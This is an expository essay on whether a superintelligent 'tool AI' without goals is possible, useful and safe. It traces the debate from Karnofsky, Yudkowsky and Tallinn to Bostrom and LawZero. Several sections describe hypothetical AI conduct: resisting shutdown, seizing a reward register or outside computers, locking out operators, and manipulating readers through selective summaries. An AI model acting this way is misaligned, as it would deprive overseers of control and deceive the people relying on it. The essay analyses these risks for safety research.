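# Superintelligent machines without a will of their own: the case for tool AI and its weaknesses

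## What a capable machine without a will of its own would be

Tool AI is a proposed form of artificial intelligence that has no goal of its own. It computes answers or plans and shows them to people, who decide whether to use them. According to the discussion site LessWrong, Holden Karnofsky of the charity evaluator GiveWell coined the term, and his example was Google Maps, which plots a route but doesn't drive the car. The idea attracts most attention as a possible way to use superintelligence safely, meaning a system much better than the best humans at nearly every kind of thinking. Many fears about superintelligence concern machines that pursue aims their makers did not intend. A machine with no aims might supply the same knowledge without that danger, but researchers have disagreed for well over a decade about whether it would.

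A route planner takes a start and a destination, searches the road network for the quickest route, and draws it on a screen. A self-driving car runs the same search and then drives the route. If a flood closes a road, the planner's route stays wrong until someone requests a new one, while the car detects the water, searches again and drives around it. Both find routes equally well, but only the car acts on them. The dispute over tool AI is about how much of this difference would remain if the machine produced drug designs or economic policies instead, and understood them better than anyone reading its output.

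### Four senses of "no will"

People who say a machine has no will of its own may mean any of four things. They may mean that it has no goals, in that it doesn't choose its outputs to bring about a particular future or adjust them when obstacles appear. They may mean that it has no power to act, that it shows no initiative and sits idle between requests, or that it has no consciousness. These claims are easy to confuse, but some can be true of a machine while others are false.

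A machine can have a goal without having initiative, much power to act, or consciousness. A weather service that automatically publishes a forecast every six hours has initiative and a little power to act, but nothing in it favours sun over rain. A chess engine that can only print its next move has almost no power to act, but it has a goal because it ranks moves by whether they lead to a win. In an example from Scientific American, a robot's only task is to fetch coffee. It could stand idle until someone sends it, but once it sets off, disabling its own off switch would raise its chance of success. Waiting for a command therefore doesn't limit what the robot does while carrying it out. *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, by the AI researcher Steve Omohundro (2016), extends his analysis of goal-seeking to companies, insect hives and bacteria. We can see that a bacterium moves towards food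 without deciding whether it feels anything.

The debate is mainly about goals, because they strongly affect what a system will do and are hard to identify. Engineers can list the connections and permissions that give a system power to act, and they can see whether it runs between requests. Consciousness may matter morally, but it has little bearing on what a system will do. In a trained network, goals would lie somewhere among billions of numbers, and no one can simply read them off. Researchers even disagree about how to measure them, as the titles *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) and *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) indicate.

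An agent is a goal-directed system that acts in the world, usually taking many steps without anyone approving each one, as the self-driving car does. An oracle is a system whose only output is answers to questions. The 2012 paper *Thinking inside the box* defines it as an AI that "does not act in the world except by answering questions", which limits what the system can do but not how it chooses its answers. Suppose a company trained a route planner to keep drivers looking at the screen. The planner would still be an oracle, because it would only answer questions, but it would not be a tool in the strict sense, because it would select routes for their effect on the driver.

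The ordinary planner minimises estimated travel time, which could be called a goal. But it calculates that estimate from its stored map, and the estimate is the same whether or not anyone drives the route.

### Possible, useful enough, safer

The case for tool AI combines three claims that need separate tests, because any of them can fail alone. The possibility claim is that a machine could reach superhuman ability across most fields with no goals of its own. The usefulness claim is that such a machine would solve human problems about as well as one that acts for itself, or at least well enough that people would choose it. The safety claim is that people would keep control of it more easily. A route planner, for example, may be perfectly safe and still lose the market, since passengers who want to sleep will pay for a self-driving car. It may also be popular and do harm, if drivers trust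 its directions over what they see on the road.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) addresses the worry that non-agentic systems would lose out to rivals, because querying databases, running simulations and executing code usually involve planning-like loops. It proposes putting the loop in a scaffold, which is ordinary program code that calls a model repeatedly and gives it tools or memory. People can audit that code, while the model only supplies estimates. This makes it plausible that a component without goals can be part of a useful system, but it does not show that such a system would match one trained end to end to act, and the paper leaves the design of a full agent to later work. The proposal also moves part of the safety question into the scaffold, because code that acts on the model's estimates can turn the whole system into an agent, just as connecting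 a route planner to a car's steering produces a self-driving car.

### How training can leave goals out or put them in

Pretraining means training a model to predict text or other data from a fixed collection. A language model receives the start of a passage and assigns a probability to each possible next word. Its score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the word that actually follows, and training adjusts the model's internal numbers to raise that score over an enormous number of passages. Using the logarithm means that accurate probabilities score best on average. If a traffic predictor gives a jam probability q when the true probability is p, its average score is p log q + (1 − p) log(1 − q), which is highest when q equals p. The training therefore rewards accuracy and favours neither jams nor clear roads. If every jam is counted twice, the best report becomes 2p/(1 + p),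 so an even chance of a jam is reported as 67 per cent. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) makes the same distinction, describing a classifier trained on plain log likelihood as not goal-directed, but one that puts double weight on a class as having a preference.

Reinforcement learning trains a system by having a person or a program reward its outputs or actions according to how well they turn out. Training then makes highly rewarded behaviour more likely in similar situations. Where rewards arrive over many steps, the target is the expected sum of future rewards, so the system can learn to accept a lower reward now for a larger one later. If developers rewarded the route planner for minutes saved on real journeys, training would strengthen any habit that lowered the measured minutes, whether it was a better route or an alarming warning that put drivers off long trips.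 *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* points out that the reward is a number in a computer's memory, and that the computer is part of the world in which the system acts. Under mild assumptions, the policy with the highest long-run reward is therefore to take control of that number. The paper compares this to a bear that performs tricks for fish until it is strong enough to take the fish. The result concerns an ideal maximiser, though, and a trained network may be far from one.

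Developers of leading language models generally use both methods, starting with pretraining. *AI Safety Report 2026*, a heise online news story about an international expert report, notes that work on improving capabilities increasingly focuses on the refinement that follows pretraining and includes reinforcement learning. This complicates the possibility claim, because if the newest abilities depend on rewards, the systems that best fit the description of a disinterested predictor may not be the most capable.

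### Why almost any goal makes survival useful

The main reason to care whether a machine has goals is an argument Omohundro made in a March 2008 talk, published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009). He considered a robot whose only goal is to play chess. It can't play if someone turns it off, so by its own measure shutdown is among the worst outcomes, and it will act to prevent it. Extra computers and energy would improve its play, so it will acquire them, with no built-in concern for whoever loses them. It will also protect its goal, because a changed goal would mean less chess. No programmer has to add these behaviors. They are instrumental goals, meaning goals that are useful for almost any aim.

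*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) gave the argument its general form. Many intelligent agents will probably pursue self-preservation, keeping their goals intact, better thinking, better technology and more resources, because these raise the chance of achieving a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations. A modest final goal does not obviously prevent this. An agent that maximises its expected success at making 32 paperclips can make them and then keep using resources to recount them, as long as using those resources does not count against its goal and no other action scores higher. Bostrom adds, however, that his argument for self-preservation assumes a final goal that extends some way into the future, and that acquiring resources may not be worthwhile for an agent that has strong rivals or no easy way to gain them.

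*AI prediction case study 5* splits Omohundro's thesis into a weak claim, that a generic AI design could end up with the drives he describes, and a strong claim, that it very likely would. It finds strong evidence for the weak claim. The strong claim depends on treating AI designs in general as maximisers of a utility function, a rule that gives each outcome a number, and not every design is obviously of that kind. The Responsible Intelligent Systems blog post *The fantasies around "basic AI drives"* (2018) objects to the step from winning at chess to threatening people and seizing resources. The objection has some merit. A conventional chess program searches through board positions, which include no off switch or electricity supply, so its plans cannot involve either. Omohundro's argument applies only to a system that has a goal about the wider world and a model of how its own actions affect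 that world.

The argument also assumes that the system has a goal. Omohundro opened his talk by defining an intelligent system as one that attempts to accomplish some goal by acting in the world, and his later one-sentence versions of the argument all start from "If your goal is to play good chess". Bostrom's thesis is likewise about agents with final goals. Survival matters in this argument because it helps a system achieve its goal, so the argument doesn't apply to the route planner, which has no goal that staying on would serve. Supporters of tool AI can therefore accept the whole argument, but they still need to give a reason to think that a very capable system could really be without goals. Omohundro and Bostrom had no need to discuss this, because they started from systems that have goals.

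### Agency in three parts

LawZero, the organisation developing Yoshua Bengio's proposed Scientist AI, uses a more detailed account of agency. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) divides agency into affordances, goal-directedness and intelligence, each a matter of degree. Affordances are the actions open to a system. A scale can only display weights, a chess robot can move pieces, and a language model with internet access can send emails and run code. Goal-directedness is the capacity to prefer one outcome in the environment to another, all else being equal. Intelligence covers learning, memory and reasoning from what the system knows. On this account, the route planner and the car may be equally intelligent, but the car has far more affordances and favours arrival over other outcomes.

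Dangerous agency needs intelligence, affordances and goals together. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* holds that eliminating any one of them would be enough to mitigate most categories of loss-of-control risk. A year later, Fornasiere and colleagues wrote that removing one substantially reduces the associated risks, a more cautious claim that is easier to defend. Affordances, for instance, can never fall to zero in a machine that anyone consults, because an answer on a screen changes the world once somebody acts on it. Giving up intelligence would defeat the purpose of building the machine. LawZero therefore plans to keep the intelligence, narrow the affordances and design the goals out.

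A user could turn a machine without goals of its own into an agent without changing the model itself. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* describes how the user could repeatedly ask the system what an agent would do to reach some goal, use outside code to carry out the answers, and feed in the new observations. A person could also ask the machine for a weapon design, which is why LawZero's researchers want restrictions on access as well.

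### Capability without agency in *From AGI to ASI*

The possibility claim also has support from a company that builds agents. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, June 2026), a report largely from Google DeepMind, says that superintelligence can in theory be separated from autonomous planning and long-range goals. By its standard, a superintelligence would reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010. As systems without such goals, the report points to oracles, meaning question-answerers without goals (narrower than the 2012 definition), to Scientist AI, and to "myopic" systems that optimise only for immediate or near-term rewards.

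Genewein and colleagues base this claim about what is theoretically possible on existing proposals, not on a proof or a working superintelligence. Their own measure of general intelligence even fits the claim poorly. It comes from the Legg-Hutter score, which is an agent's average performance across all computable tasks, each with its own reward. A pure predictor scores zero until something turns its predictions into choices. Elsewhere in the report, Genewein and colleagues describe prediction as a search through hypotheses and planning as a search through policies, which makes the two easier to picture separately. A system might do a great deal of the first and none of the second, but it is harder to say whether it could search hypotheses well without also planning how to direct its own effort.

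They caution, however, that human oversight is slow and expensive, so economic pressure favours removing it. They expect the most influential systems to be fully autonomous agents, even if superhuman performance does not strictly require agency. They also doubt that an oracle in use is as passive as it looks. In their view, a question-answering model that interacts with a lasting world is already an agent whose actions are pieces of text. Even if its only goal were to reduce its future prediction errors, it would have an incentive to make the world more predictable and to lead users towards questions with easier answers. For example, a route planner trained to predict arrival times accurately over several years could reduce its errors by sending drivers down roads where traffic varies little.

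## Up to 2012: Karnofsky's proposal for tool AI and Yudkowsky's reply

In 1960 the mathematician Norbert Wiener, in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, compared intelligent machines to slaves. An owner wants a slave to be both intelligent and obedient, but Wiener thought that complete intelligence and complete subservience do not go together. Tool AI is an attempt to avoid choosing between them. A machine without aims doesn't need to be obedient, because it has none that could conflict with an order.

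Proposals for machines that only answer questions were common enough by 2008 that Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote a general reply. He worked at the Singularity Institute, a small non-profit that studied the dangers of advanced AI. In *Dreams of Friendliness*, Yudkowsky (2008) argued that even a question-answerer needs goals, because it has to decide how to think. He reasoned that almost everything a computer could print is useless, so a program that reliably prints brilliant answers must be hitting a very small target. This argument proves less than it seems to, because a program can hit a small target without caring about the outcome. A route planner does this, since most sequences of streets lead nowhere near the destination.

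The comments on *Dreams of Friendliness* already contain an argument from competition. One reader predicted that the builders of an oracle would lose to a robot army from a rival with a different strategy, while their own AI screamed to be let out. Another replied that an oracle would have no reason to scream, since it doesn't care who wins. The response was that it wouldn't need to care, because if its owners asked the relevant question, it would advise them to install 300,000 lines of code for an agent.

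Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, whose *Thinking inside the box* (2012) supplied the definition of an oracle, treated the proposal as a problem of confinement. They examined ways of controlling an oracle and concluded that it might be safer than an unrestricted AI but could still be dangerous. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, a report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, compares oracles with "genies", which try to grant their owners' wishes, and "sovereigns", which act on their own goals. Oracles seem more benign than either, though they may still have goals.

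### Calculate, then show

Holden Karnofsky, co-executive director of GiveWell, thought this discussion left out the most ordinary kind of software. He was assessing whether the Singularity Institute deserved donations. The institute hoped to see "Friendly AI", a goal-directed system whose goals are safe for humanity. Karnofsky (2012), in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, objected that the institute's staff assumed, with little argument, that any advanced AI would be an agent. Luke Muehlhauser, the institute's executive director, read a draft and replied that the complaints were either correct or still lacked a clear written answer. He put the one about tools in the second group.

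The LessWrong post *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2* reprints his argument about tools in full. The argument starts with Google Maps, which scores possible routes and leaves the driver free to ignore the best one. One could fit a utility function to the program's behaviour afterwards, as one can to any behaviour, but no such function drives the program, and deceiving the driver would not raise any score.

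Karnofsky then reduced the difference between a tool and an agent to one instruction. Both calculate, from an existing data set D, which action A would maximise some quantity P. The agent then executes A, while the tool summarises the calculation for a person, showing what A is, what would probably happen along the way, and which other actions also score well. Watson, the IBM program that played the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, ran as an agent when it spoke its answers. Its engineers could as easily have had it list its best candidate answers with their scores.

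Karnofsky thought programmers could separate choosing an action from carrying it out, because practically all existing software can run as a tool and usually does. He also suspected, without great confidence, that intelligence consists of listing and scoring possible actions before carrying any of them out. If that boundary exists in the code, a programmer can leave out the instruction to execute. The remaining program has no instruction to make P large in the world, so he considered it a category error to say that the program "wants" P.

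In *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*, Yudkowsky (2012) answered the claim about existing software with counterexamples. Computers reallocate memory, cars adjust their fuel mixture, factory robots move, and trading programs place orders within microseconds, all without waiting for human approval. He argued that people overestimate how much software gives advice because they see only the part that interacts with them. These examples refute the claim that software usually advises and leaves the decision to people, but they don't show that it can't work that way. Although nobody would buy such a car, one could be built to display a proposed fuel mixture and wait for the driver's approval.

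Karnofsky distinguished his tool from the oracles that the institute discussed. As he understood them, an oracle was either a machine with dangerous goals that people held captive, or a machine with a carefully designed goal of answering helpfully, which might be as hard to specify as Friendly AI itself. His tool had no goals of either kind. It might misread a question and rank the wrong action first, but he saw no reason to expect deliberate trickery. He also thought that tools would be the best way to make agents safe, because engineers could put a utility function into a tool and read what it recommended before giving the same function to an agent.

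People who discussed the subject with Karnofsky kept raising the same three objections. One was that advanced AI would probably arise from a program rewriting its own code, and that this process must produce an agent. Karnofsky doubted both claims. Self-improving programs had not yet led to many "explosions" in ability, and a tool could go through a set number of rounds of improvement and come out as a better tool. Any program able to improve its own general intelligence would also probably be clever enough already to be very useful.

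Others feared that a system might do something dangerous to collect the data it needed for its scores. Karnofsky's tool takes its data set, D, as given. If more data would help, it displays what to collect and why. People could later let it collect some kinds of data by itself, in areas where its proposals had proved sound.

Karnofsky answered the objection about a race for power less directly. He accepted that someone might well build an agent to get ahead of rivals, but argued that such a person would already be ignoring ordinary caution and would be unlikely to apply a theory of Friendly AI. He thought the proper remedy was security that prevents people from launching unsafe agents. One commenter objected that a programmer in a hurry might use such a theory if it came as finished code. Karnofsky's answer has some force as a criticism of the Singularity Institute but little as a defence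 of tools, because he didn't dispute that a safe tool could lose to a dangerous agent.

### The program, line by line

Karnofsky stated the design most clearly in a short program he had written a year earlier, in an exchange with Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who defended the institute's work. Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011) talked by phone on 10 May 2011 and then argued by email until late June. The first version of the program had two lines, one to predict what a hypothetical action would lead to and one to print the prediction. In plain words, the fuller version is as follows.

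```
goal = a scoring rule built from the user's request
for each action on the list of possible actions:
    outcome = predict(action, data)
    score = goal(outcome)
    if score beats the best so far, keep this action
report the action kept
```

The opening line turns a request into a scoring rule, a utility function for this one question. Karnofsky only needed this step to interpret the user's request as well as another person would. The program then goes through every action on a fixed list. For each one, `predict` estimates what would happen if someone took it, using a fixed set of data larger than any human could process. Karnofsky thought only this function had to exceed the abilities of existing people and computers. The next two lines score the predicted outcome and keep the action if its score beats all the earlier ones. If U is the scoring rule, F the predictor and D the data,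 the loop finds the action *a* for which U(F(*a*, D)) is highest.

Suppose a town asks how to reduce road deaths, and the program considers three actions. F predicts nine deaths a year if the town does nothing, six with a lower speed limit and four with new roundabouts. U scores outcomes with fewer deaths higher, so the program selects the roundabouts. The last line then displays this plan on a screen like that of Google Maps, which breaks it into parts and shows the predicted effects at different times and under different assumptions. The council can rule out anything too expensive and run the program again. To turn the program into an agent, a programmer would only have to replace `report` with a command that orders the roundabouts.

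Karnofsky asked which function worried Tallinn, and Tallinn chose the predictor. He came to see it as hiding every hard problem, since they had agreed that the machine would be generally intelligent and had put all its intelligence there. He also suggested testing any oracle design by asking what the machine would do with a really hard question, such as whether P equals NP (whether every problem with quickly checkable solutions can also be solved quickly). Tallinn thought the machine would obviously prefer a future in which it had the answer. It might also know physics better than its makers, so he asked what would stop it from doing damage while working the answer out. On the phone he had mentioned the extreme case, a machine that turns the whole planet into computing hardware to finish its calculation.

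Karnofsky replied that people estimate the consequences of actions without performing them, and that a computer can evaluate a formula without interfering in the world. He is right about the program as written, which includes no preference for futures that contain an answer. But he also expected researchers to build the predictor by working out how the human brain makes predictions and running the same method on better hardware. He thought learning by trial and error was infeasible for general intelligence because it would require a perfect simulation of the real world. Developers instead produced today's leading models through training, so no one can confirm by reading the code that these models only predict.

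Tallinn and Karnofsky both thought the tool would be unsafe with some users. Tallinn described a trivial "master" program that repeatedly queries the predictor for which data to send to the internet in order to remove oxygen from the atmosphere. Karnofsky agreed that adding such a loop would probably be easy, but he was more afraid of the tool's owner. He thought the machine would help its users get whatever they wanted, including weapons good enough to take over the world, and that the first reckless person to switch one on would probably win. He considered it safe with a user who had good intentions and accepted checks by other people.

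Tallinn ended by saying that, as he understood it, Karnofsky was at least 99 per cent sure that the first general AI would be a tool of this kind, that it would have no side effects, and that nobody would use it to create a different kind of AI. Tallinn put the chance of all three below 10 per cent because of the number of conditions alone, and probably below 1 per cent once he weighed other evidence. Karnofsky said that Tallinn's summary wasn't exactly his position but might be close enough. Only the absence of side effects is a claim about the program. The other two conditions depend on what people build first and what they do with it, which careful programming can't settle.

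### Four parts that nobody had written

Yudkowsky asked what each part of the same program would have to do. He counted four "magical" components, meaning only that no one had yet said how they would work. The machine would have to understand what the user wants, model the world, find a plan without trying every possible action, and explain the plan to the user. He wrote that an instruction to make suggestions and do nothing else is "just more English" rather than a specification.

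The loop over all possible actions is the easiest part to criticize. A plan with 20 steps and ten choices at each step has 10²⁰ versions, and a computer that checked a billion of them every second would need more than 3,000 years. A sensible route planner doesn't check every route. Yudkowsky would start with a method called A*, which uses an estimate of the remaining distance to decide which partial routes to extend first. Faster variants guarantee only a route within a known factor of the best. The route the user gets then depends partly on the search method, not only on what the user asked for.

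The Rubik's Cube is a clearer example because prediction and scoring are both perfect. Anyone can work out exactly where a sequence of turns leads and count the turns. Yet by Yudkowsky's account it took 15 years to prove that some position needs at least 20 moves, and another 15 to produce a program that solves every position in 20 or fewer. So neither a flawless predictor nor a faster brain that planned only by human instinct would have been enough. People got down to 20 moves by studying the structure of the puzzle and writing software that searches it in a way no brain does. Yudkowsky concluded that a machine meant to do better than humanity on such problems must be able to do original research and write its own code.

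This objection applies to Karnofsky's program, because the loop cannot run as written. How much it matters for safety depends on what engineers put in the loop's place. Route planners have the same problem and solve it with the search algorithm A*, and they are still tools. One commenter compared a chess program, which applies a fixed search to a fixed representation of the board, with a system that researches at length and writes new programs for its own experiments. The research system would be much more effective and potentially much more dangerous. Bostrom later went further and argued that a powerful search could find dangerous plans even in a machine without goals.

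In the comments, Karnofsky tried to describe the world model more exactly. He used AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical definition of an ideal learning agent, which no real computer could run. An engineer would have the program compute and print AIXI's best policy, ask questions about it, and adjust the program until the policy looked safe, before carrying it out by other means. Yudkowsky answered that AIXI could not represent the task. It predicts its own inputs by combining a huge range of programs, and none of them has to contain anything that people would recognise as a tumour or a town. Its designers can therefore tell it to maximise some feature of its inputs, but not the number of patients cured. Karnofsky replied that he had chosen AIXI because it was precisely defined, not because he thought it was promising. He pointed out that Google Maps also works from limited inputs and calculates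 in ways he could not follow, yet engineers had made its predictions understandable.

The best thing about Karnofsky's design is that a tool does much less harm than an agent if it misunderstands its user. Armstrong (2012), in *Tools versus agents*, imagined asking a superintelligent machine to prevent human suffering. An agent might kill everyone. A tool would put that plan on a list, and people would reject it. They would probably have to reject many more, since the next entries might differ only in whether they used plagues, nuclear weapons or nanobots, and plans to lobotomize people would follow. A good plan might not appear at all. Armstrong still thought the list worth having, because it would expose the misunderstanding and let people correct it. This works only if they can tell from the tool's output what each plan would do.

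### Explaining a plan to someone who could not have found it

Armstrong thought the top plan would probably be to run a certain algorithm, fund a certain laboratory and send a certain email to a politician, or would be a long series of commands to type, rather than "kill all humans". Readers would have to rely on the summary. Yudkowsky gave the example of Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer, where the true answer to why a pawn must move is a tree of billions of possible continuations. Or a machine might produce a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer. People couldn't work out for themselves whether the protein folds as predicted, but they could make it and test it. Computers can also check some answers that no person could have found, such as formal proofs, and this would matter a good deal by 2026. There is no similar test for a plan to reorganise the world economy.

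A summary also has to leave things out, because every action has more effects than anyone could read about. In the comments, Yudkowsky imagined two plans for getting his grandmother out of a burning house, one of which destroys her music collection. A program that lacks the information that people value music might not mention the loss. To choose which effects to report, it needs some model of what its readers care about. If that model is wrong, the summary can omit something important even when the prediction is perfect.

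An obvious remedy is to require explanations that people understand. Yudkowsky thought that this raised other problems, and he borrowed an example from a commenter called Viliam_Bur. A patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The machine replies that he will soon die, that nothing can prevent it, and that the report is 99.999 per cent reliable. In despair, the patient kills himself, which gets rid of the disease at no cost and makes the forecast correct.

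The story requires only a change in what the program maximises, not malice. Karnofsky's loop looks for the action *a* with the highest U(F(*a*, D)) and then displays it. The program in the story looks for the message *m* with the highest U(F(*m*, D)), where F now predicts everything that follows once the patient has read *m*. Suppose an operation cures 70 per cent of the patients who have it, and those who refuse it stay ill. An accurate leaflet persuades 60 per cent of patients to have the operation, so it cures 42 per cent of them. A leaflet that exaggerates the success rate persuades 90 per cent and cures 63 per cent. A program that picks leaflets by the number of cures will pick the false one, and so steer patients instead of informing them, even though its medical knowledge is the same in both cases.

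In *What exactly is the difference between a “tool” and an “agent”*, a forum member asked how a tool told to maximise something differs, at the machine level, from an agent programmed to maximise the same thing. A commenter under Yudkowsky's reply had an answer that fits the two formulas: an oracle works out which action would have the highest utility and outputs it, while an agent works out which output would have the highest utility.

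Changing the scoring rule doesn't help if the program still scores what happens after the reader reads the message. If the program maximises the reader's happiness, messages that talk people into taking drugs will score well. If it maximises the accuracy of the reader's beliefs about the future, it can score by making the future fit the belief, as it did with the patient. Armstrong tried the rule that people in the future should agree that the summary was good. A plan to lobotomise everyone could pass under the label "cure all humans", and so could a plan to rewire people's minds until they agreed. He concluded that the criterion for a good summary takes the place of an agent's utility function, and that a bad criterion is as dangerous as a bad utility function. People can't choose the criterion by comparing sample summaries, because they don't know what the samples summarise. Spot checks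 and practice on toy problems would help, but he put little weight on them.

Karnofsky's solution was to keep the printing simple. In his AIXI proposal, one fixed procedure prints the policy and another answers questions about it, and neither tries to maximize a utility function. Such a program never compares messages by their effects, so it cannot prefer a misleading one. Yudkowsky doubted that it could make an alien plan intelligible without reasoning about what its readers would understand. He cited the winning entry for the Netflix Prize, a contest in predicting film ratings. The entry blended 107 algorithms, and he thought people would struggle to find out why it recommended a particular film. Karnofsky guessed that its makers had good interfaces for finding this out.

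Another commenter gave a better reason for doubt. Google Maps engineers know that every answer will be a route, so they can decide in advance to draw a line on a map, but a machine that answers every kind of question needs a general method for working out what is useful to show. Printing answers in a fixed format therefore protects readers from manipulation but may leave them with a plan they can't judge. A machine that adapts its explanations to each reader can make much more of the plan clear, but then someone has to specify what counts as a good effect on the reader.

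### Which objections hit the tool that Karnofsky described

The story of the cheapest cure is not a problem for Karnofsky's program, as long as `predict` estimates what would happen if the patient took an action. The program might still rank suicide first, because it removes the disease at no cost. But the screen would clearly show the option as suicide, so the patient would reject it, add that he wants to live, and run the program again. The safeguard Karnofsky had in mind works in this case.

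However, a commenter on *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2* noticed that `predict` could estimate either what happens if people carry out an action or what happens if the computation outputs that action. The loop looks the same in both cases. If `predict` estimates the effects of the output, every score includes the reader's reaction. Fixed printing then no longer protects anyone, because the program has already chosen the action for the effects of displaying it.

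Much of Armstrong's case depends on that reading. He imagined a plan that begins by killing Abdul, then Beatrice, then Claude. People would grow suspicious and stop after the first few murders, so the plan would fail, and the tool would never propose it. It would instead propose plans that people can't or don't want to stop, and he feared that this would select for plans that seduce their readers. Commenters replied that whether this happens depends on what P measures. If P covers how people respond to seeing a plan, Armstrong's worry applies. If the program ranks each plan as though people will carry it out in full, the murderous plan can stay on the list, and people can see the murders in it.

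A commenter on Yudkowsky's reply suggested a way to build in that assumption. The programmers would replace the real user in the machine's model of the world with one who always follows its recommendations. The machine would then report what this imaginary user does. It would gain nothing by tricking this user, because a plain instruction would work just as well. Yudkowsky called the suggestion ingenious in a certain sense but would not have built it literally. He asked how the program would report the actions, and whether anyone would check for systematic differences between the altered model and the true one. Such differences are likely, since real users hesitate, make mistakes and change their minds.

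Some readers thought the two sides had different machines in mind. One suspected that Karnofsky meant something transparent and much less powerful than Armstrong's superintelligence, whose plans rest on long chains of inference that its operators can't see. Tallinn had suggested something similar in 2011, writing that either the tool was safe because it fell well below human level in some crucial skill, or it was an oracle that only seemed safe because they were imagining it at work in a narrow field. But Karnofsky said his tool was not necessarily narrow. He also didn't object when Tallinn went on to assume a machine that outperforms the best human teams at every intellectual task, including programming.

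Karnofsky therefore can't meet the objections by making the tool more modest. They pose little problem for a modest tool in a well-understood field, with a display that engineers designed for that field, but such software was already common in 2012. The objections about search and explanation apply to the far more capable machine he proposed. So does Tallinn's point, which Karnofsky largely accepted, that a few extra lines of code would turn it into an agent. The objection about manipulation applies only if the program scores its own output by the effects of that output.

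Karnofsky ended the debate by saying that he and Yudkowsky had different intuitions about a technology that did not exist yet, and that he saw no clear way to settle the matter. The example of Google Maps doesn't settle it because, as one reader remarked, Google Maps has nothing like a concept of a user. By contrast, a machine that forecasts the effects of an economic policy has to model people, including the officials who read its forecasts.

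## 2014 to 2016: dangerous plans from plain search, and why agents may outperform tools

Nick Bostrom returned to oracles and tools in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). In its tenth chapter, he sorted advanced machines into four types and argued that the tool, the type that looks most harmless, could do the same damage as an agent even though nobody gave it a goal. Two years later, the essayist Gwern Branwen argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that people would abandon tools even if they were safe, because agents would beat them in the market and also become more intelligent.

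### Oracles, genies, sovereigns and tools

Bostrom kept the familiar division into oracles, genies and sovereigns. A genie waits for a new command after carrying out each one, while a sovereign may pursue long-range aims. His fourth type, the tool, is software that nobody designed to pursue goals. These categories include ordinary systems. *Superintelligence 15*, Katja Grace's guide to the chapter for an online reading group, lists the pocket calculator as an oracle that is already superhuman in a narrow field. Grace adds that an AI with an office job and no plans to take over the world would count as a sovereign.

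Bostrom thought the types would end up with much the same abilities, because each can more or less imitate the others. An oracle does this when people keep carrying out its answers and asking for the next step. The types still matter because they suggest different ways of keeping control. If asked for a bridge, a genie would build one, while an oracle would supply blueprints. Bostrom remarked that anyone who meant to keep a genie under strong physical confinement might do better to ask for blueprints instead.

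Bostrom didn't think it was obvious which designs were safer, however. Like Karnofsky, he worried that operators might misuse a machine that worked as intended. He considered an oracle that would refuse to answer whenever it predicted that answering would lead to catastrophe. This would block some misuse, but the oracle would have to forecast the effects of its answers and decide on that basis whether to give them. Karnofsky had kept his tool simple partly to avoid having it make such choices.

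Grace placed the types on two scales, one for how far a machine pursues goals and one for how much say people have in what it does. Tools usually come with a lot of human oversight, but they don't have to. For example, she imagined a program that reads scientific papers all day and writes accurate popular books, without trying to bring about any particular result.

### How a search could find a harmful plan

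Karnofsky had expected useful AI to look like existing software. Bostrom replied that a modern economy contains too many tasks for programmers to write special software for each, and that some tasks would change before the programmers had finished. Software that could take on new tasks by itself would have to learn, reason and plan across many fields. He also expected programmers to leave more and more of their work to software. In the extreme case, they would write only a formal test of success, and the software would search until it found a solution that passed.

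Such a search can return things its users never imagined. Bostrom describes an experiment that used an evolutionary search to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular electrical wave, without a capacitor, a part that seemed indispensable. The search still produced a circuit that passed the test, but it was a crude radio that picked up signals from computers elsewhere in the laboratory and amplified them. The researchers had tested for a wave without specifying where it should come from.

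When a superintelligent machine searches through plans instead of circuits, an unexpected solution could be a disaster. If the machine only displays the plan, people have a chance to notice the danger, though the problem Armstrong raised about summaries applies here too. Bostrom's second worry is harder to deal with because the damage comes before there is any answer to inspect.

A program searching a huge number of possibilities has to choose where to look first, what data to gather and how to spend its computing time. Simple programs follow fixed rules, but a sophisticated one might make a plan. It would then need a test for whether a plan is good enough, such as a high enough probability of finding a solution in the time allowed. Suppose the operators allow 30 days and the software looks for a plan with at least a 95 per cent chance of success. Using only the laboratory's own computers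 gives an 80 per cent chance. Seizing a thousand outside computers as well raises this to 93 per cent. If the software also locks out the operators, who might otherwise interrupt it, the chance rises to 97 per cent, and only this plan passes. The software then carries out the plan as a normal part of its search.

Bostrom thought such plans would appear once the software was capable enough, and that their first step might be to remove human beings. He concluded that a tool's safety may be an illusion. If powerful search is likely to produce agent-like behaviour anyway, he wrote, programmers would do better to build an agent from the start, because they could then see more easily which criteria determine what it does.

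The argument requires a strong search, but the part of the program that manages the search must also treat outside computers and operators as things it can change, predict how changing them would affect the search, and have some way of doing it. Most software that manages a search chooses only which branches to explore and how much memory to use, and locking someone out is not among its options. An engineer could keep those limits even in a program whose candidate solutions concern the whole economy. But an engineer who wanted faster results would have a reason to let the same general intelligence plan the search too, and to let it rent more computers when it ran short.

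### Whether a search has anything to protect

A common reply to Bostrom is that a search procedure has no self to protect. A search compares candidates, such as the possible moves in a chess program, and cutting the power doesn't lower any candidate's score. An engineer can also pause a conventional constraint solver halfway through a problem and work out exactly what it will do next, even if they can't guess the solution. This is much harder with a trained network.

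Abram Demski's essay *Selection vs Control* offers useful terms for this dispute. *Search-in-Territory vs Search-in-Map* summarises selection as setting out options and comparing them, and control as usually operating directly on the outside world. Bostrom's runaway search begins as selection and ends up controlling its own hardware. To make that change, the program needs more than additional options to compare. It also needs permissions and connections, which people can see and withhold. So the reply works well against the idea that every powerful search will start defending itself, but it is weaker against a general-purpose program that can already run code on other machines.

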